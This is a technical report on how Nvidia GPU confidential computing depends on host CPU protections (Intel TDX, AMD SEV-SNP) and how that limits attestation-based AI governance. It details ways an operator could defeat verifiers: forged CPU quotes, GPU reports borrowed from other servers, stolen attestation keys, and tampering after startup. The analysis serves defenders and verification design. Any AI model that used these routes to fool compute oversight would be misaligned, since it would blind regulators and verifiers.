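# Nvidia GPU Confidential Computing and Its Dependence on the Host CPU: Published Attacks and What They Mean for AI Governance

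## What a GPU server's attestation is meant to prove

Nvidia's confidential computing mode is a setting on its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which many companies use to train and run large AI models. In this mode, a GPU keeps the code and data it is processing private from whoever runs the server, and it can produce signed evidence of what it is and which firmware it started. The mode works only when the GPU serves a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU), which in practice means an Intel chip with a feature called TDX or an AMD chip with one called SEV-SNP. Anyone who receives signed evidence from a GPU server therefore depends on both Nvidia's chip and the CPU maker's. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's CPU protections, from the Foreshadow attack of 2018 to the attacks on memory traffic of 2025 and 2026.

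Encrypting data on a network or disk is routine, but data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor works on it unencrypted, and whoever controls the machine can read it. Confidential computing runs the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to stop even the machine's own operating system from reading or altering the code and data inside. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders, with some level of assurance, from viewing the data or changing the data or code. Outsiders include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several virtual machines), the administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else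 who can physically reach the hardware.

A TEE separates roles that are usually combined. The cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The customer no longer has to trust the cloud company, but has to trust the maker much more. Purely mathematical methods such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, avoid this reliance on the maker but are far too slow for most AI work. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, accept TEEs as the more practical route but concede that their security is hard to analyse or prove rigorously.

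### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

The older kind of TEE is the enclave, which protects part of one program. Intel SGX is the main example. A developer puts the sensitive part of an application in the enclave and leaves the rest outside. Intel designed SGX on the assumption that an attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the basic firmware, and can start, pause or destroy enclaves at will.

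Splitting an application is laborious, so chip makers introduced the confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Customers can move existing software into one with little rewriting. But they must also trust the operating system inside the virtual machine and the person who administers it, because both can reach the secret data, whereas an SGX enclave shuts them out (Intel, 2024).

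Intel TDX provides confidential VMs on Intel processors. It encrypts their memory and places a piece of Intel-signed software, the TDX module, between them and the hypervisor. The trusted components of a TDX machine also include a small Intel enclave that signs attestation evidence, so a weakness in enclaves can matter to a server even if its customers use none. Intel says in its TDX white paper that the design does not stop an attacker with physical access from replaying old memory contents, or the hypervisor from refusing to run the VM.

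Before SEV-SNP, AMD introduced memory encryption for virtual machines in 2016 and extended the protection to the processor's registers a year later. Both versions assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. Even with encryption, an attacker without the key can scramble a virtual machine's memory or restore an old copy of its encrypted contents, and the software inside will generally not notice. According to the white paper that introduced it (AMD, 2020), SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor and ensures that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The processor enforces this by recording the owner of every page of memory in a table and refusing writes from anyone else.

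AMD's design also treats every device plugged into the server, including a GPU, as untrusted. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100 GPU, is meant to bring the GPU inside the protected area. The mode covers model weights, users' prompts, generated text and the intermediate results of the calculation. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, it also encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU has its own internal defences, but it still depends on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, states that the mode cannot operate independently of a confidential VM.

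### How attestation works

Attestation is a way for hardware to give signed evidence of what it is and what software it started. The signed document is called an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. It mainly contains a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software or firmware that the machine loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.

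Suppose that an operator (whoever runs the servers and can reach them physically) has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, or 10,000 GPUs in all. The operator tells a verifier, the outside party that checks the evidence and acts on it, that these servers run only approved code. For a single server the check goes roughly like this, following the consortium's example protocol and AMD's account of how a customer releases secrets:

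1. The verifier opens a secure channel to the server and sends a challenge, a number that it has never used before.
2. Software in the confidential VM passes the challenge to the hardware and asks for a report. It can add the hash of a public key that it has generated for itself.
3. The hardware puts together the measurement, which it took as the virtual machine started, the firmware versions, the challenge and the hash of the key.
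4. The hardware signs all of this with its attestation key, a secret key that belongs to that one chip and for which the chip's maker has issued a certificate.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate. It looks for its own challenge, which rules out a report saved from last month. It then compares the measurement with its list of approved software, and the patch level (the firmware and microcode versions in the report) with the maker's current list.
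6. If everything matches, the verifier accepts the server or sends it a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model, locked so that only the virtual machine from the second step can open it.

An AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret in the silicon combined with the versions of its trusted firmware, so old firmware cannot produce a signature that passes for one from newer firmware. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, describes how Intel's TDX module records the initial firmware and configuration before the virtual machine starts and keeps four more registers for measurements taken afterwards. Intel's signing enclave then checks the module's report and turns it into a quote. The GPU produces a separate report with its own key, so the verifier also needs a cryptographic link, or binding, showing that the CPU's and GPU's evidence come from the same machine.

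A verifier can enforce attestation by releasing a model's decryption key only to a server that passes, so the model cannot run on one that fails. If the verifier only reads reports, it can detect a problem but not prevent the model from running. For this reason, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users to make the decryption of sensitive data depend on attestation. It adds that the software for doing this is immature and that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure a whole system.

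If one confidential VM on each server takes all eight GPUs, the verifier in the example collects 1,250 CPU reports and 10,000 GPU reports at every check. Even if all of them are genuine, they show only that 1,250 servers started approved software, which is a narrower claim than the operator's statement. They don't cover servers that the operator never declared, and the measurement of approved software stays the same after someone exploits a security hole in it. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of the architecture of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. The reports are evidence about the machine, and the verifier still has to decide whether to trust it.

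### Why AI governance wants it

Attestation-based governance means using attestation to enforce or check rules on AI chips, which could let an outsider verify compliance without seeing what a company needs to keep secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could show a regulator or a treaty body what kind of work its chips are doing while hiding the model's design, weights and training data. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the idea to proving which model produced a particular output. In *Attestable Audits*, Beresford (2025) proposes that a model's owner and an auditor load the model and the tests into a TEE, so that neither has to hand its material to the other, and that the TEE then attests the results for a public register. Attestation could also give several parties joint control of a model. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that releases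 a model, or the key to it, only after a device passes attestation. If several governments or companies each held a share of that key, and each released its share only to a server whose report showed the agreed code, the model could not run until all of them consented. In all of these schemes, the party under inspection also runs the machines. The hardware's readiness depends on its generation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writing about the H100 in April 2026, considers TEEs better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to whole training runs, while the Blackwell study of August 2026 describes a protected area that spans several GPUs.

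### How much access the adversary has

Whether the evidence can be trusted depends heavily on the adversary's level of access, and the published attacks can be sorted into three such levels.

Software control means that the adversary controls the host's processor, firmware, operating system and hypervisor as far as software allows, but does not touch the hardware. A hacker who has taken over the operator's network has this access, and so does a dishonest administrator working remotely. SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Nvidia's mode all aim to withstand such an adversary, though the adversary can always shut the work down. If a verifier stops receiving reports from 40 of the 1,250 servers, it cannot tell from the missing reports alone whether the operator is cheating or repairing them.

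A brief visit adds one short period with the server's case open, which a maintenance technician could manage, or someone who handles the machine in a warehouse before delivery. Industry documents disagree on whether confidential computing should resist attacks made with this kind of access. The consortium says it should resist simple physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection to memory or plugging a hostile device into a port, but admits that vendors differ over replay and other attacks on integrity. AMD excludes tampering with the memory connection of a running machine, saying that such attacks are very complex and need a lot of local access. When researchers reported a method that combined software control with access to the motherboard, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) repeated that this was out of scope and announced that no fix would follow. Schneier, writing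 about an attack called TEE.fail that he says takes three minutes, objects that these products are supposed to guard against physical access. AMD did publish the limit in advance, but that is little help to the verifier in the example, since the operator's own staff can open any of the 1,250 servers on any day.

An adversary with full ownership controls who enters the building, can keep a server on a workbench for months, and can ruin a few machines while learning how to attack them. The consortium puts the most demanding physical attacks out of scope, such as removing a chip's layers one by one or probing it with an electron microscope, along with tampering at the chip factory. Its stated aim is to make attacks uneconomic for a machine's owner, and it grants that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. A treaty inspector could well be facing a nation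 state. The attestation reports do not help the verifier judge this risk. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that confidential VMs rely in practice on a reputable cloud company to keep the hardware safe, yet attestation includes no information about who operates the machine. The verifier in the example knows the operator's name from the contract or the treaty, but would have to learn by other means whether the server that answered is in the hall it inspected.

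### How the guarantee can fail

A TEE fails to protect secrets when an adversary obtains data it was supposed to hide, such as model weights or a user's prompts. The adversary doesn't have to read memory directly. In a side-channel attack, it infers the data from effects of the computation, such as how long an operation takes or how much power the chip draws. AMD leaves it to the customer's software to defend against several attacks of this type. Losing the weights may be a disaster for their owner, but the operator's statement that its servers run only approved code can still be true.

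An adversary alters the computation by changing code or data while it runs. Suppose a server's approved code logs every training run for the verifier, and the operator manages to disable the logging an hour after the virtual machine starts. The server's report is authentic, and its measurement is correct because the hardware took it at startup. The verifier's check therefore still passes, even though the server is no longer running the approved code.

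An adversary forges evidence by producing a report that the hardware never made, or by making real hardware sign something untrue. The most direct way is to steal the attestation key. Because the key is a secret inside the chip, an attack that can only read secrets is enough to forge evidence if it reaches the key. Whoever holds the key can sign a report containing any measurement, from any computer, without running a TEE. The theft can affect more than the server it came from, because a verifier that doesn't record which chip signed which report might accept 1,250 reports all signed with one stolen key. Some attestation schemes deliberately hide the chip's identity to protect privacy. The consortium's requirements include revocation, under which verifiers stop accepting signatures from a compromised key, but revocation starts only once somebody other than the thief knows about the theft.

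## How Nvidia's GPU protection depends on the host CPU

A GPU in confidential mode takes all its work from the confidential VM it serves. Software inside that VM sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, holds the keys, checks the GPU's attestation report and controls when work may begin. If an attacker controls the VM, the GPU's own protections do little for the customer, because the GPU cannot distinguish the attacker's instructions from the customer's.

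### How a confidential H100 starts

An H100 enters or leaves confidential mode only on a privileged command from the host, according to Nertney (2023) in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, Nvidia's set-up instructions for AMD servers. The host writes the setting to a memory chip attached to the GPU and then resets the GPU, since a running GPU cannot change mode. The host, which the customer does not trust, therefore controls whether protection is on. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) point out in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by Nvidia and Microsoft, that the GPU's report records the mode, so a customer who reads it will notice if the host has left protection off. The report also identifies a developers' mode, which uses the same software paths as confidential mode but without the protections.

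After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes its memory, including any keys left from an earlier session. It then sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its plug-in devices. The firewall blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures a chip. It also blocks access to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the customer's data and code. The GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out, must encrypt whatever they write outside this region, and its compute engines cannot access anything outside it. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, because an attacker could use them as a side channel.

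Several small security processors inside the GPU have to start one after another. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the H100 study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs the order from the open-source parts of Nvidia's software, Nvidia's patents and a forum post by one of its engineers, because Nvidia publishes no full specification. On boards with a separate controller made by Microchip, that controller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP also checks its own firmware, using code fixed in the chip. It then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and the GSP starts the Secure Processor, known as SEC2.

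The Nvidia driver, the software that operates the GPU, supplies the GSP's firmware. The driver runs inside the confidential VM and has to place the firmware in memory that the host can alter. The host would gain nothing by altering the firmware, because the signature would no longer match. The researchers could not observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2, because that happens inside the chip.

The driver and the GSP now agree on a shared master secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and both derive the same 44 session keys from it. Thirty-two of the keys belong to the H100's eight copy engines, which have separate keys for each direction and for applications and the operating system's kernel. The other twelve protect commands, error messages and smaller transfers. An attacker who steals one session key can read or forge only the traffic under that key, but the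 master secret would let them derive all 44. Each channel to a copy engine also counts its encrypted messages, so the GPU rejects an old one that the host sends again. The GPU allows only one SPDM session each time it starts. If the driver exits, the VM loses the keys, and according to Nvidia's operations guide (2025), the GPU refuses a new session until a reset has wiped it.

Next, software in the VM asks the GPU for its attestation report. The report contains 64 measurement records, which cover settings fixed at the factory, the firmware, the small programs that the driver loaded, and the state of the firewall and the debugging interfaces. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key that it derives from its firmware measurements and a secret fused into the chip. The software checks the report much as the verifier in the earlier example does, against values that Nvidia publishes. Some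 measurements can change while the GPU runs, so the VM can ask for a fresh report at any time.

The VM declares the GPU ready if the check succeeds, and the driver accepts no work until then. According to Nvidia's August release notes (Nvidia, 2025), either Nvidia's attestation software or the user sets the ready flag. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a stricter process, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. On the H100, though, the keys exist before anyone has checked the report, and the driver holds back the work. A verifier should therefore trust the ready state no more than it trusts the VM that declared it.

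### From the VM's memory to the GPU and back

The session keys are needed because the CPU's hardware stops the GPU from reading the VM's private memory. Data has to take a detour through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all reach (Nvidia calls it a bounce buffer). A user's prompt travels like this:

1. The prompt arrives over an encrypted network connection, and software in the VM decrypts it. From then on every program in the VM with access to it sees plaintext. The CPU encrypts the VM's private memory with the VM's own key, so the memory modules hold only ciphertext.
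2. The driver encrypts the prompt again, this time with a session key, and copies the ciphertext into the staging buffer.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory.
4. The compute engines work on plaintext. On an H100 the prompt is also plaintext in the GPU's memory chips, which sit in the same package as the processor. Nvidia considers this memory "secure against everyday physical attack tools" and does not encrypt it.
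5. The answer returns the same way. A copy engine encrypts it into the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it inside the VM.

The prompt is therefore plaintext at both ends and ciphertext in between. The host can copy the ciphertext but can't read it, and if the host changes it, the transfer fails. Model weights and GPU programs take the same route.

In steps 2 and 5, ordinary software on the CPU does the encryption. The Blackwell benchmark confirmed this for data returning from the GPU by probing the decryption function of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside the VM. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data, the probe recorded 17,505 decryption calls that handled 8.44 GiB. So in normal operation the session keys and the decrypted data both pass through the VM's memory, where anyone who breaks into the VM can find them.

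### What an attacker gains by controlling the VM

The confidential VM holds the driver, the master secret, the software that checks the GPU, and the customer's data in plaintext. The VM checks the GPU, but neither Nvidia's published start-up sequence nor the IBM and Ohio State reconstruction includes a step in which the GPU checks the VM. Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's requires additional software.

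Suppose an attacker breaks the CPU's protection on one of the 1,250 servers in the earlier example, while its GPUs work as Nvidia designed them. Even if the attacker can only read the VM's memory, they can see prompts before the driver encrypts them, answers after it decrypts them, and model weights as they pass through the VM on their way to the GPU.

An attacker who steals the session keys can decrypt whatever passes through the staging buffer, including ciphertext that the host recorded earlier under the same keys. How far back the attacker can decrypt depends on how often the driver changes its keys. According to Nvidia's release notes, in August 2025 the driver could not change them on Blackwell GPUs, or on Hopper servers that give eight GPUs to one VM. For the Hopper servers, Nvidia advises customers who want new keys to shut down the VM and start another. If such a VM ran for three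 months without a restart, a single theft of its keys would expose three months of recorded traffic.

An attacker who can also change what the VM does can use the GPU itself. The driver can request a copy of data from the protected region, and the GSP encrypts it with a key the driver holds. The attacker can therefore read weights the customer loaded earlier, even if no copy remains in the VM. The attacker can also load different programs onto the GPU or alter the weights. The GPU checks commands and transfers for tampering, but the attacker's will pass because the attacker signs and encrypts them with the correct keys.

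The GPU's report will not reveal the attack either. The GPU is genuine, its firmware is unmodified and its firewall is on, so a fresh report will be authentic and will match Nvidia's published values. The attacker could skip the check and set the ready flag anyway, but has little need to. The measurements that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list cover the GPU's firmware, settings and internal state, but not the customer's programs or the operating system of the VM that sends them. Evidence about the VM has to come from the CPU, whose protection the attacker has just broken.

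Some protections remain. The GPU's identity key is fused into the chip, and as far as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* could establish, only SEC2 can read it. The attacker therefore can't sign GPU reports on another machine, make this GPU attest to firmware it hasn't loaded, or install firmware Nvidia hasn't signed. GPUs that serve other VMs have their own master secrets, so the attacker can't read their traffic. A reset wipes the GPU's memory and keys before the next customer uses it.

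All of this assumes that the GPU remains secure, but an attacker inside the VM is well placed to break that security. Several published attacks on Nvidia GPUs, including cache side channels and code injection, generally require direct access to the GPU alongside the victim. An attacker outside the VM lacks this access until they take over the VM. The same study concludes that any compromise of the confidential VM effectively undermines the integrity of the GPU's protection. It cites eight publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX.

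### What the host can learn from outside the VM

An attacker who controls only the host is limited to the data that crosses the staging buffer and the PCIe link. The IBM and Ohio State researchers measured how much that data reveals. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s. They assigned only one H100 to a confidential VM because the software on their machine did not yet support more. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, replaced OpenSSL with their own version to observe the closed parts, and inspected the shared memory from the host.

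A test of the firewall used a program that acted as a hostile host and read the GPU's main 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in total. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, returned a nonzero value.

The conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* summarise this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That is a little generous, because most of the addresses had returned nothing useful before the mode was on. A better measure is the number of readable values, which fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, a reduction of 99.7%. The researchers don't know what most of the remaining registers do, and they call on Nvidia to explain why the host needs them. Their program only read the registers, so the result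 doesn't show whether a host could change any of them.

The researchers then traced six paths that data takes between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Instructions for managing the GPU, and the replies | Contents are encrypted. Message headers and queue positions are readable, and the host could change the positions to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
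| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small amounts of data that the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | Contents are encrypted. The time taken separates large transfers from small ones |
| Memory faults | Notices that a program has used memory wrongly | Contents are encrypted. A counter shows when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Operations that let the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses | Working traffic is encrypted. The queue that sets up the channels is exposed, but SEC2 rejects commands with a wrong signature |
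| Memory wiping | Orders to erase memory that a program has released | Orders are signed but readable. The signal that the job is finished has no protection |
| CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform | Prompts, weights, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

To study the first path, the researchers decoded the traffic using 1,588 command types extracted from Nvidia's development software. For the second, they logged all 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) in the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range. An observer could therefore tell roughly how large a transfer was, but not what it contained.

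None of these leaks exposed a prompt, a weight or a key. They let the host follow what the GPU is doing, which may be enough to guess the type of work. The possible interference is more worrying for a verifier, because a host that could drop or repeat management commands would affect the computation without breaking any encryption. The paper argues that this is possible but reports no experiment demonstrating it. The unprotected signal on the wiping path raises a similar concern, since a forged signal might make the driver treat the GPU's memory as erased when it isn't. The complete wipe at reset does not rely on that signal.

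The CUDA path matters most for AI because it carries the model and the prompts, but it is also the least understood. The researchers saw the CUDA software collect its encryption keys from the driver but could not follow what it did with them, and they label their account of the rest as speculation. The OpenSSL probe in the Blackwell benchmark supports that account for bulk data returning from the GPU, but it was part of a performance study that explicitly left security out of scope. For the launch settings of GPU programs and the queues that schedule them, the customer has to rely on Nvidia's claim that the encryption is complete.

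The researchers disclosed all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions as well as the contents, and hiding the timing differences. The paper does not report a fix, but it notes that newer drivers have separate keys for the wiping path. One of these is an encryption key that nothing uses yet, and the researchers think Nvidia may eventually use it to hide the wiping orders.

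### Hopper and Blackwell compared

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, which Nvidia sells in eight-GPU servers, and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. The differences between the two generations mainly concern physical access to the GPU and its connections.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell B200 | Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
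| GPU memory | In the processor's package, unencrypted | In the processor's package, sources conflict on encryption | Outside the package, traffic encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted when one VM has eight GPUs | Encrypted | Not applicable with one GPU per VM |
| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or all eight | One, or up to eight | One |
| Route between CPU and GPU | Encrypted staging buffer | Encrypted staging buffer | Encrypted staging buffer |

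It is unclear whether the B200 encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the B100, a close relative, introduced memory encryption. Nvidia's release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor's package and so are easier to reach. The Blackwell benchmark says in general terms that data is protected in GPU memory, but it lists only the PCIe link, the command channel and the links between GPUs as places where the B200 encrypts data. Until Nvidia documents otherwise, a cautious verifier should assume that data in a B200's memory is plaintext, as it is in an H100's. Reading it would require opening the chip's package while the GPU was running, which the IBM and Ohio State researchers judge would very probably destroy the chip.

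The links between GPUs are a more practical weakness. In 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a Hopper design in which GPUs would encrypt everything they sent each other over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. But Protected PCIe, the mode Nvidia eventually released for eight Hopper GPUs, encrypts only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. Traffic over NVLink and through the switches that join the GPUs stays unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* attributes this decision to performance, citing an Nvidia presentation.

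If the eight GPUs in each of the example operator's servers are H100s, the operator therefore has to choose between two setups. It can run eight confidential VMs with one GPU each, so all traffic leaving a GPU is encrypted. Or it can give all eight GPUs to one VM, which a model too large for a single GPU will usually need. In that case, anyone who can tap the links inside the server, including the operator's own staff, might read or alter the traffic between GPUs without attacking the CPU.

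Blackwell closes this gap. According to Nvidia, the B200 and the newer B300 support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Software support came later than the hardware. Release notes from August 2025 still limited a confidential VM to one B200, while Nvidia's current documentation lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. In the Blackwell benchmark, training on eight B200s ran 10% to 13% slower in confidential mode, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs. Text generation with a well-configured model was about 1% to 3% slower.

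None of these improvements makes the GPU less dependent on the CPU. On the B200, as on the H100, the driver inside the confidential VM manages the staging buffers and encrypts the data that goes into them. Both CPU makers are working on encrypted direct links that would let a GPU read the VM's private memory. These links would remove the staging buffers, but the driver and the plaintext would still be in the VM.

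### Which CPUs Nvidia supports

A verifier also needs to know which processors can host these GPUs, because each brings its own record of attacks and fixes. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, part of its current documentation for running software containers in confidential VMs, names four processor generations:

- AMD Milan and Genoa
- Intel Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids

Nvidia supported fewer host CPUs when it introduced the feature in 2023. The H100 then worked with AMD's Milan and Genoa and with Intel's Sapphire Rapids, an older generation that is not on the current list. TDX on Sapphire Rapids was in early access at the time and available only to selected customers. The IBM and Ohio State study used a machine with Genoa processors, and the Blackwell benchmark used one with Granite Rapids.

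The list is not complete. Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* uses as its example a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two AMD EPYC 9555 processors from Turin, the generation after Genoa. It refers readers to a separate compatibility matrix for the full set of combinations. It also describes how the host checks, before starting a confidential VM, that the CPU's protections, the memory encryption and the GPU's firmware are in the expected state. These checks help an honest operator avoid mistakes, but a verifier can't rely on them because a dishonest operator would control the host that runs them.

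A flaw in SEV-SNP can undermine the protection of both an H100 and a B200 if they run with affected AMD processors, and switching to a newer GPU would not fix the flaw.

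## Checking the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together

A verifier checking a GPU server must examine two sets of evidence, one rooted in the CPU maker's keys and one in Nvidia's, and then decide whether both describe the same machine. The tools for examining each set are well developed. But to link the two sets, the verifier depends on software in the confidential VM, the part of the server that an attack on the CPU puts at risk.

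### The verifier's procedure

For one of the 1,250 servers in the earlier example, with eight GPUs and one confidential VM, a full check extends the single-report check described earlier to the GPUs:

1. The verifier sends the VM a new random number, which the VM passes to the CPU and to each GPU for their reports.
2. The verifier checks the signature on the CPU's report and follows the certificates up to Intel's or AMD's root certificate. The maker signs the root certificate itself, so the verifier needs to have obtained it beforehand from a source it trusts.
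3. It compares the CPU report's patch level and measurements with the expected values.
4. It checks the signature on each GPU's report, follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
5. If everything matches, it releases the secret to the VM, or records the result if it has no secret to release.

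Intel, AMD and Nvidia can supply the expected measurements for their own firmware, but only whoever built the VM's software can say what its measurement should be. The verifier has to build the approved software and calculate the measurement itself, or trust someone who did. Each routine software update changes the measurement, so the verifier needs the new value before the operator installs the update.

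A quote can have a valid signature and the right measurement even if the host can read the VM it came from. TDX has a debug mode that gives the hypervisor access to a VM's private memory and processor state. The quote records this mode in a separate field, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026), a draft that engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The verifier has to reject any quote that shows debug mode switched on, even if everything else matches.

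The GPU check depends on Nvidia being reachable. The documentation for Intel's online attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, describes a version that checks GPU evidence locally, but even this version gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia (Intel, 2026). In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate expires on December 31, 9999. Such a certificate would stay valid until Nvidia revoked it, so a verifier that skipped the revocation check would keep accepting a compromised GPU.

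### How Intel and AMD sign the CPU's report

On an Intel server, two SGX enclaves produce the signature on a TDX quote. The quoting enclave generates the attestation key that signs quotes, and the provisioning enclave certifies that key with a provisioning key, which is unique to the CPU and has a certificate from Intel. The verifier follows the chain from the quote to the attestation key, the provisioning key, an intermediate Intel certificate and finally Intel's root.

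TDX depends on more of SGX than the enclave that signs quotes. Kostal and colleagues list the provisioning enclave among the components a TDX user has to trust, and their format includes its version along with those of other SGX components. An attacker who can read the memory of SGX enclaves could steal the attestation key and sign quotes for VMs that don't exist. Stealing the provisioning key would be worse, because the attacker could use it to certify any number of new attestation keys. Neither theft requires breaking the TDX module or a customer's VM.

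AMD uses a small security processor inside each SEV-SNP processor instead of enclaves. The security processor signs the report directly with the key derived from the chip's secret. AMD certifies that key through an intermediate certificate, which leads to AMD's root.

A flaw in SGX doesn't affect AMD's reports, but an attack that deceives AMD's security processor does. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that could let a malicious host pass off a VM running hostile software as an approved one (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

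AMD also issues a second kind of signing key, which a cloud company loads onto its processors. The certificate for this key identifies the company rather than the chip, which helps the company keep customers from tracking its machines. A verifier trying to count 1,250 servers should insist on each chip's own key.

### Why the GPU's report doesn't show which CPU it serves

Nvidia's report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode and running firmware Nvidia has approved. It does not identify the confidential VM that the GPU serves or the CPU in the same server.

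An honest VM can identify the GPU it is using, because its driver shares session keys only with that GPU. The verifier cannot see that session. It receives a GPU report from the VM and has to trust the VM that the report came from a GPU attached to that VM.

Suppose the operator wants to use the eight GPUs in one server for an undeclared job, with confidential mode off. To pass the check, it needs eight GPU reports that contain the verifier's latest random number. It could forward the number to eight GPUs in another server and present their reports as coming from the first. Each report would be genuine and fresh, and nothing in it would contradict the operator's claim.

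The approved software normally prevents this, because it requests reports only from the GPUs it is using. If the operator altered it to fetch reports from elsewhere, the CPU's report would show a different VM measurement. The link between CPU and GPU therefore depends on the VM's measurement, which is reliable only while the CPU's protection holds. An operator that can forge a CPU report can claim to be running the approved software and attach any GPU reports it likes, as the memory-bus attack paper TEE.fail demonstrated with GPU reports borrowed from elsewhere.

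A verifier can require the VM to put a hash of the GPU reports into a field of the CPU's report that the VM can fill in freely. The CPU's signature then covers both sets of evidence, so nobody can swap the GPU reports unnoticed on their way to the verifier. But SEV-SNP firmware signs whatever the VM puts in this field without interpreting it, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft about a related problem with network connections. The signature therefore shows that software in the VM supplied the hash, not that the CPU checked the GPUs.

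The pairing can also change after the check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's threat model as assuming a host that can detach GPUs, reattach them and reassign them to other VMs. A reset would end the GPU's session with the VM, so the host could not quietly take over the session. But the verifier would not detect the change until it requested new evidence.

### Combined attestation services

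Several companies offer or propose a single result that covers both the CPU and the GPU. This saves the verifier a lot of work, but the result can't link the two more strongly than the underlying evidence does.

Intel Trust Authority accepts evidence from a TDX VM with H100 or B200 GPUs. Software in the VM collects a quote from the CPU and separately collects evidence from each GPU through Nvidia's driver, then sends everything in one request. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result. Intel checks the certificate on Nvidia's result and includes that result in its own. Intel calls the two services independent verifiers and says that GPU evidence alone isn't a complete solution.

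In this workflow, neither company checks that the GPUs are attached to the CPU that signed the quote. Only the measured software that gathered the evidence and the single request that carried it link the GPUs to that CPU. Intel's sample result shows the same random number for both listed GPUs. That would rule out old GPU reports, but a GPU in another building could have signed the same number just as quickly.

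One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the verifier in the example would need 1,250 requests for each round of checks. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a result, and the verifier's random number may expire while it waits. The verifier should therefore decide in advance how long a server may go unchecked before the gap counts as a breach. Otherwise, an outage at Nvidia could look like non-compliance by every operator at once.

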